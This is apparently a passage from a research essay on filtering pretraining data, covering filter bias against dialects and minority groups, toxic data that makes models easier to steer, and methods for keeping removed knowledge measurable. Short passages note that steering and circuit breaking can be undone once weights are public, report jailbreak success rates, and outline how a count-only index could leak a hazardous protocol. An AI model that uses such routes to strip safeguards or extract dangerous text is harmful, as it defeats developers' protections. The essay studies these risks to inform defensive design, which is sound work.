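The filter in the example removes 50,850 documents, and fewer than 2 percent of them are hazardous. Losing the harmless ones can affect other measurements, because real filters make most of their mistakes on particular kinds of text rather than on a random sample.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a widely used corpus made from one month of Common Crawl. One of C4's filters dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. By their count, this filter removed 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

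Only 31 percent of a sample of removed pages belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages and found that 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list also removed 42 percent of the pages that a classifier labeled as African American English and 32 percent of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labeled as white-aligned English.

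These dialect figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 pages from C4 that the same classifier had labeled as their dialect. Recognizable features of the dialect appeared in 45 percent of the pages when the classifier was 50 to 60 percent confident, but in only 23 percent when it was at least 90 percent confident. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The labeled pages also included hip hop lyrics. Nearly 15 percent overlapped with lyrics before the word list was applied and 12 percent afterward, so lyrics account for about a fifth of what the list removed.

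Deas and colleagues found that African American English was rare in all 12 current corpora they examined, but its share varied greatly with the filtering. It made up 0.18 percent of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03 percent in FineWeb, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset. They also tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. This test used pages that the classifier had labeled with at least 80 percent confidence. If those labels were as poor as the ones in C4, the result partly reflects how the filters treat mislabeled text, such as lists of rappers' names.

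In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups that face discrimination even rarer in the data. In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report that a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. However, these appear to be percentages of sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they indicate which filter responded, not how often filtering removes such sentences from a corpus. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the filters disagreed,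 so the figure for ordinary web text could be quite different.

Quality filters have similar side effects. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest on its own. For example, doubling local home values raised the average score by one percentage point.

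The subject of an article mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. News from unreliable outlets scored no differently from news from reliable ones. A filter like this would increase the share of political text in a corpus and reduce the share of text in which people describe their own lives, without making the text any more accurate. If a researcher used the resulting model to measure how common an opinion is, the result would mainly reflect people who write like journalists.

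So to undo a filter, the developer would need a separate pair of error rates for every subject that someone might later want to measure. For C4's word list, taking the dialect labels at face value, the correction for African American English relative to white-aligned English is 0.938 / 0.58, or about 1.6. Nobody could have calculated that correction from how well the list removes pornography.

### The case for keeping some unwanted text

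Removing all unwanted text can also make a model worse at recognizing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the total, and they trained two models at each percentage.

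Li and colleagues expected the toxic text to help because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. If it rarely encounters a concept, it may represent the concept in nearly the same direction as something unrelated, so that changing one also changes the other. They first showed this in a tiny model with 12 patterns to learn and only four dimensions. As they gave it more examples of the rare patterns, the directions for those patterns moved away from the others.

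In the larger models, the researchers looked for a similar effect using probes, simple classifiers that separate toxic from harmless statements using only a model's internal activity. They fitted one probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. With 25 percent 4chan text in the training data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average. This gain is small, but more heads also had highly accurate probes, and those heads are the useful ones for correcting the model. The test statements were mostly subtle, machine-generated hate speech, so the models had probably learned more than the style of one forum.

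The effect on later correction was much larger. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts about 13 minority groups. Steering means shifting the output of the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
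| Tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Tuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than it damaged the clean model's, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar damage. Weak steering of the 4chan model did less damage than medium steering of the clean model and resulted in lower toxicity, 16.3 compared with 28.3. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10 percent of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again.

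Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. Some of the benefit could come from the extra text, whatever its content. They also report that attacks designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded less often against the steered 4chan model, 38.5 percent of the time compared with 46 percent. With 200 attack prompts, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

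An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found a much smaller loss from filtering. Removing the most toxic 9 percent of the Pile reduced a model's score for generating toxic text by 18 percent and its score for identifying such text by only 1 percent. Li and colleagues' result is mainly about how easily developers can correct a model afterward, which these scores do not measure.

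For measurement, the uncorrected models matter most. Their toxicity rose with the toxic share of the corpus up to 20 percent, as expected if toxicity reflects the training data. But the model trained on C4 alone scored 41.4, probably mostly because the prompts themselves were often toxic, and making a tenth of the corpus toxic added only 8 points. As with text about misaligned AI, a high score doesn't mean that a large share of the corpus contains what is being measured.

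### Why hazardous knowledge is different

The argument for keeping toxic text does not apply well to text about weapons. A developer can accept a model that is occasionally rude, because one insult does little damage. But a single working protocol for a dangerous virus could cause a disaster, so no developer would fill 10 percent of a corpus with such protocols to make the model easier to steer.

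Steering also works only while the developer controls the model. Once the parameters are public, anyone can switch steering off, much as brief further training undid circuit breaking.

Shilov and colleagues argue that even a few hazardous documents missed by a filter could be enough to teach a model their content, because larger models learn more from each example. In one experiment, they filtered Spanish stories out of a small model's training data, which consisted of children's stories in English and Spanish. Letting even a small fraction of the Spanish stories through made the model much better at Spanish. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that users could get basic French out of GPT-2, even though OpenAI had trained it on English documents with occasional French quotations.

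A model can learn a language from scattered fragments more easily than it can learn a laboratory procedure, however, because every sentence illustrates the same grammar and common words. Models learn isolated facts slowly, and in the Hubble experiments a single copy of a text had barely any detectable effect. These results make it less likely that one stray document would teach a model a protocol, but they come from fairly small models. Developers still have good reason to filter because the possible harm is so great.

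A model may be able to refuse questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about, depending on how its training data was filtered. This addresses the objection that a model can't refuse questions on a subject it doesn't recognize. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on text without medical content, then taught the largest ones to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained with individual medical words and phrases hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

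### Ways to keep both

Developers can remove hazardous text and still keep some ability to measure what they collected. The five methods below preserve different things, and developers could combine several.

| Method | What it preserves | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording counts and samples | Estimates of what the filter removed and missed | Experts' time to read documents |
| Keeping a searchable index | Counts of any phrase in the collected text | Servers, and security for the removed text |
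| Training a small unfiltered twin | Evidence of what a model learns from the removed text | About 1 percent of the main training run for a twin a tenth of the size |
| Removing single passages | The harmless text around a hazardous passage | A classifier that labels every token |
| Confining knowledge to removable parts | A full-size model that has the knowledge | About 5 to 6 percent more computation in one small model |

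Recording what a filter does takes little extra computation, because the filter already has to process every document. Processing the documents took O'Brien and colleagues a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. In the million-document example, the log would show that the filter flagged 5.085 percent of the documents. Because hazardous documents are so rare, a small error in the assumed specificity would ruin an estimate of how common they are based on that figure, as it would with other classifiers.

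Reading a sample works much better. Among 2,000 of the removed documents, experts would find about 35 hazardous ones. From this, they would estimate that the hazardous documents the filter removed made up about 0.09 percent of the collection, with a standard error of 0.015 points. Documents that the filter missed are harder to count, because 10,000 of the kept documents would contain only about one. But if experts read 10,000 kept documents and found no hazardous ones, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.03 percent of the kept text was hazardous. Together, the two samples would limit the original share to a fairly narrow range. The developer has to draw both samples before deleting anything, and could publish the counts without publishing the documents.

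Researchers can study rare phrases with a searchable index of everything collected, but not with a sample of a few thousand documents. Dodge and colleagues published C4 at three levels of filtering, from 1.1 billion documents down to 365 million, and made the text searchable. Both their figures on the word list and those Deas and colleagues obtained four years later come from comparing two of these levels. The search page was due to close at the end of 2021, and such services need continuing funding and maintenance. Elazar and colleagues ran their counts on a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, and used a separate cluster of computers for searching.

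An index of hazardous text would itself be dangerous. Returning only counts would not fully solve this, because a patient user could enter the start of a protocol, try every possible next word, and reconstruct the text from the phrases with a count above zero. The developer would have to restrict access or refuse to report small counts. An index is better suited to checking a filter's effects on dialects, occupations and political subjects.

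**A private unfiltered model.** The developer can train a second model on the unfiltered text and keep that model private. O'Brien and colleagues' matched pair shows how informative such a comparison is, although they released the unfiltered model too. A second model of the same size would double the computation needed for training. But computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, would need only about 1 percent as much as the full-size model. A filtered model of the same small size, for comparison, would need another 1 percent.

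Small models, however, may not learn the knowledge in question. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. A model trained on unfiltered text would need only about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained without medical documents, and the gap was narrower for smaller models. A small pair would therefore understate how much the removed text would have taught the full-size model. Several pairs of different sizes could show the trend, but extrapolating it would be risky. The developer would also have to protect the unfiltered models from theft.

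Filtering out single passages leaves the rest of each document in the corpus. If 50 words of a 1,000-word news report describe a disease, a document filter removes the whole report, while a passage filter removes only those 50 words. Rathi and Radford built a small classifier that labels each token as medical or not, based on the text before and after it. They either left the medical tokens in place without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a special marker.

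For the same loss of medical knowledge, this method harmed knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. It also removed medical knowledge more completely. With markers, the largest model performed only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. This method should therefore distort readings on other subjects less, but make readings on the removed subject even less informative.

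A developer might keep some of that information by training the model to predict the markers, which Rathi and Radford did not do. The model's probability for the marker after a given prompt might then show how often hazardous text had followed similar words, without the model having learned what that text said. None of these studies tried this, and it could help an attacker learn which subjects the developer considers dangerous.

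A developer can also train on the hazardous text but direct most of what the model learns from it into parts of the network that are easy to delete. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labeled as biology, only the reserved parts changed. When it trained on an article confidently labeled as something else, the researchers switched the reserved parts off. After training, they deleted the reserved parts by setting them to zero.

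The method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved parts specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly changes those parts too. In the Spanish experiment, one model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. With the reserved parts deleted, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million. The biology model, trained on Wikipedia, needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as a model trained with strict filtering, while a model that had unlearned biology after training needed 50.

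These models had at most 254 million parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion. They added a small removable module for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. One training run produced five versions of a model, one with no module and four with a single module each, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. The versions without a module performed similarly to models trained on filtered data, and the performance gap between removed and retained subjects widened as model size increased.

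This looks like the most promising way to get a full-size unfiltered twin. The developer would test the complete model privately and release it without the sensitive modules. But the complete model differs slightly from an ordinary base model. In their experiment on sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues trained it on specialist text three or four times as often as that text's share of the data would imply, so that the small modules could learn enough. Without a correction for this, an estimate of how common virology is in the data would be too high. Neither study compared the complete model's probabilities with counts in the corpus.

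### What counting cannot replace

Probing a model trained on a corpus is useful even when the developer has good counts of the documents in it, because counts measure how much text there is on a subject, not what a model can learn from that text. For example, a count of French documents in GPT-2's corpus would have been close to zero and would not have predicted that the model could produce French. The same could happen with hazardous knowledge because, as Rathi and Radford point out, some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of that subject.

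Counts can also overstate the danger. A corpus may contain hundreds of documents about a pathogen that repeat the same harmless facts, or a protocol that appears once and has no effect on the finished model. Finding out which of these documents matter requires testing a trained model, and the results apply only to models of roughly the same size and training.

A model trained on filtered text can also help check the filter. If the model scores higher on a subject than expected, the filter may have missed relevant documents, or the model may have worked out the answers from harmless ones. Either would be important for the developer to know about, and the filter's own records wouldn't show it.

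None of these studies directly measured how much diagnostic value filtering destroys. The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who fitted probes to their models to test whether the models could still recognize medical text. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones at telling medical from other text, and the gap shrank as the models got larger, but they were clearly worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had mostly learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. Such a model could help a researcher find documents on the removed subject but would be poor at sorting them by topic.

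A more direct test would use the models from O'Brien and colleagues, who have published the filtered and unfiltered versions and the data. Their strong filter probably removed a lot of ordinary medicine and biology. Researchers could take the same readings from both versions on subjects the filter did not target, such as the share of women among nurses and virologists or opinions on vaccination. They could then compare the readings with counts in the text before and after filtering. This comparison would show how far the filter moved the true shares, whether the models' readings moved with them, and whether a correction based on the filter's records brings the filtered model's readings back to the original figures.
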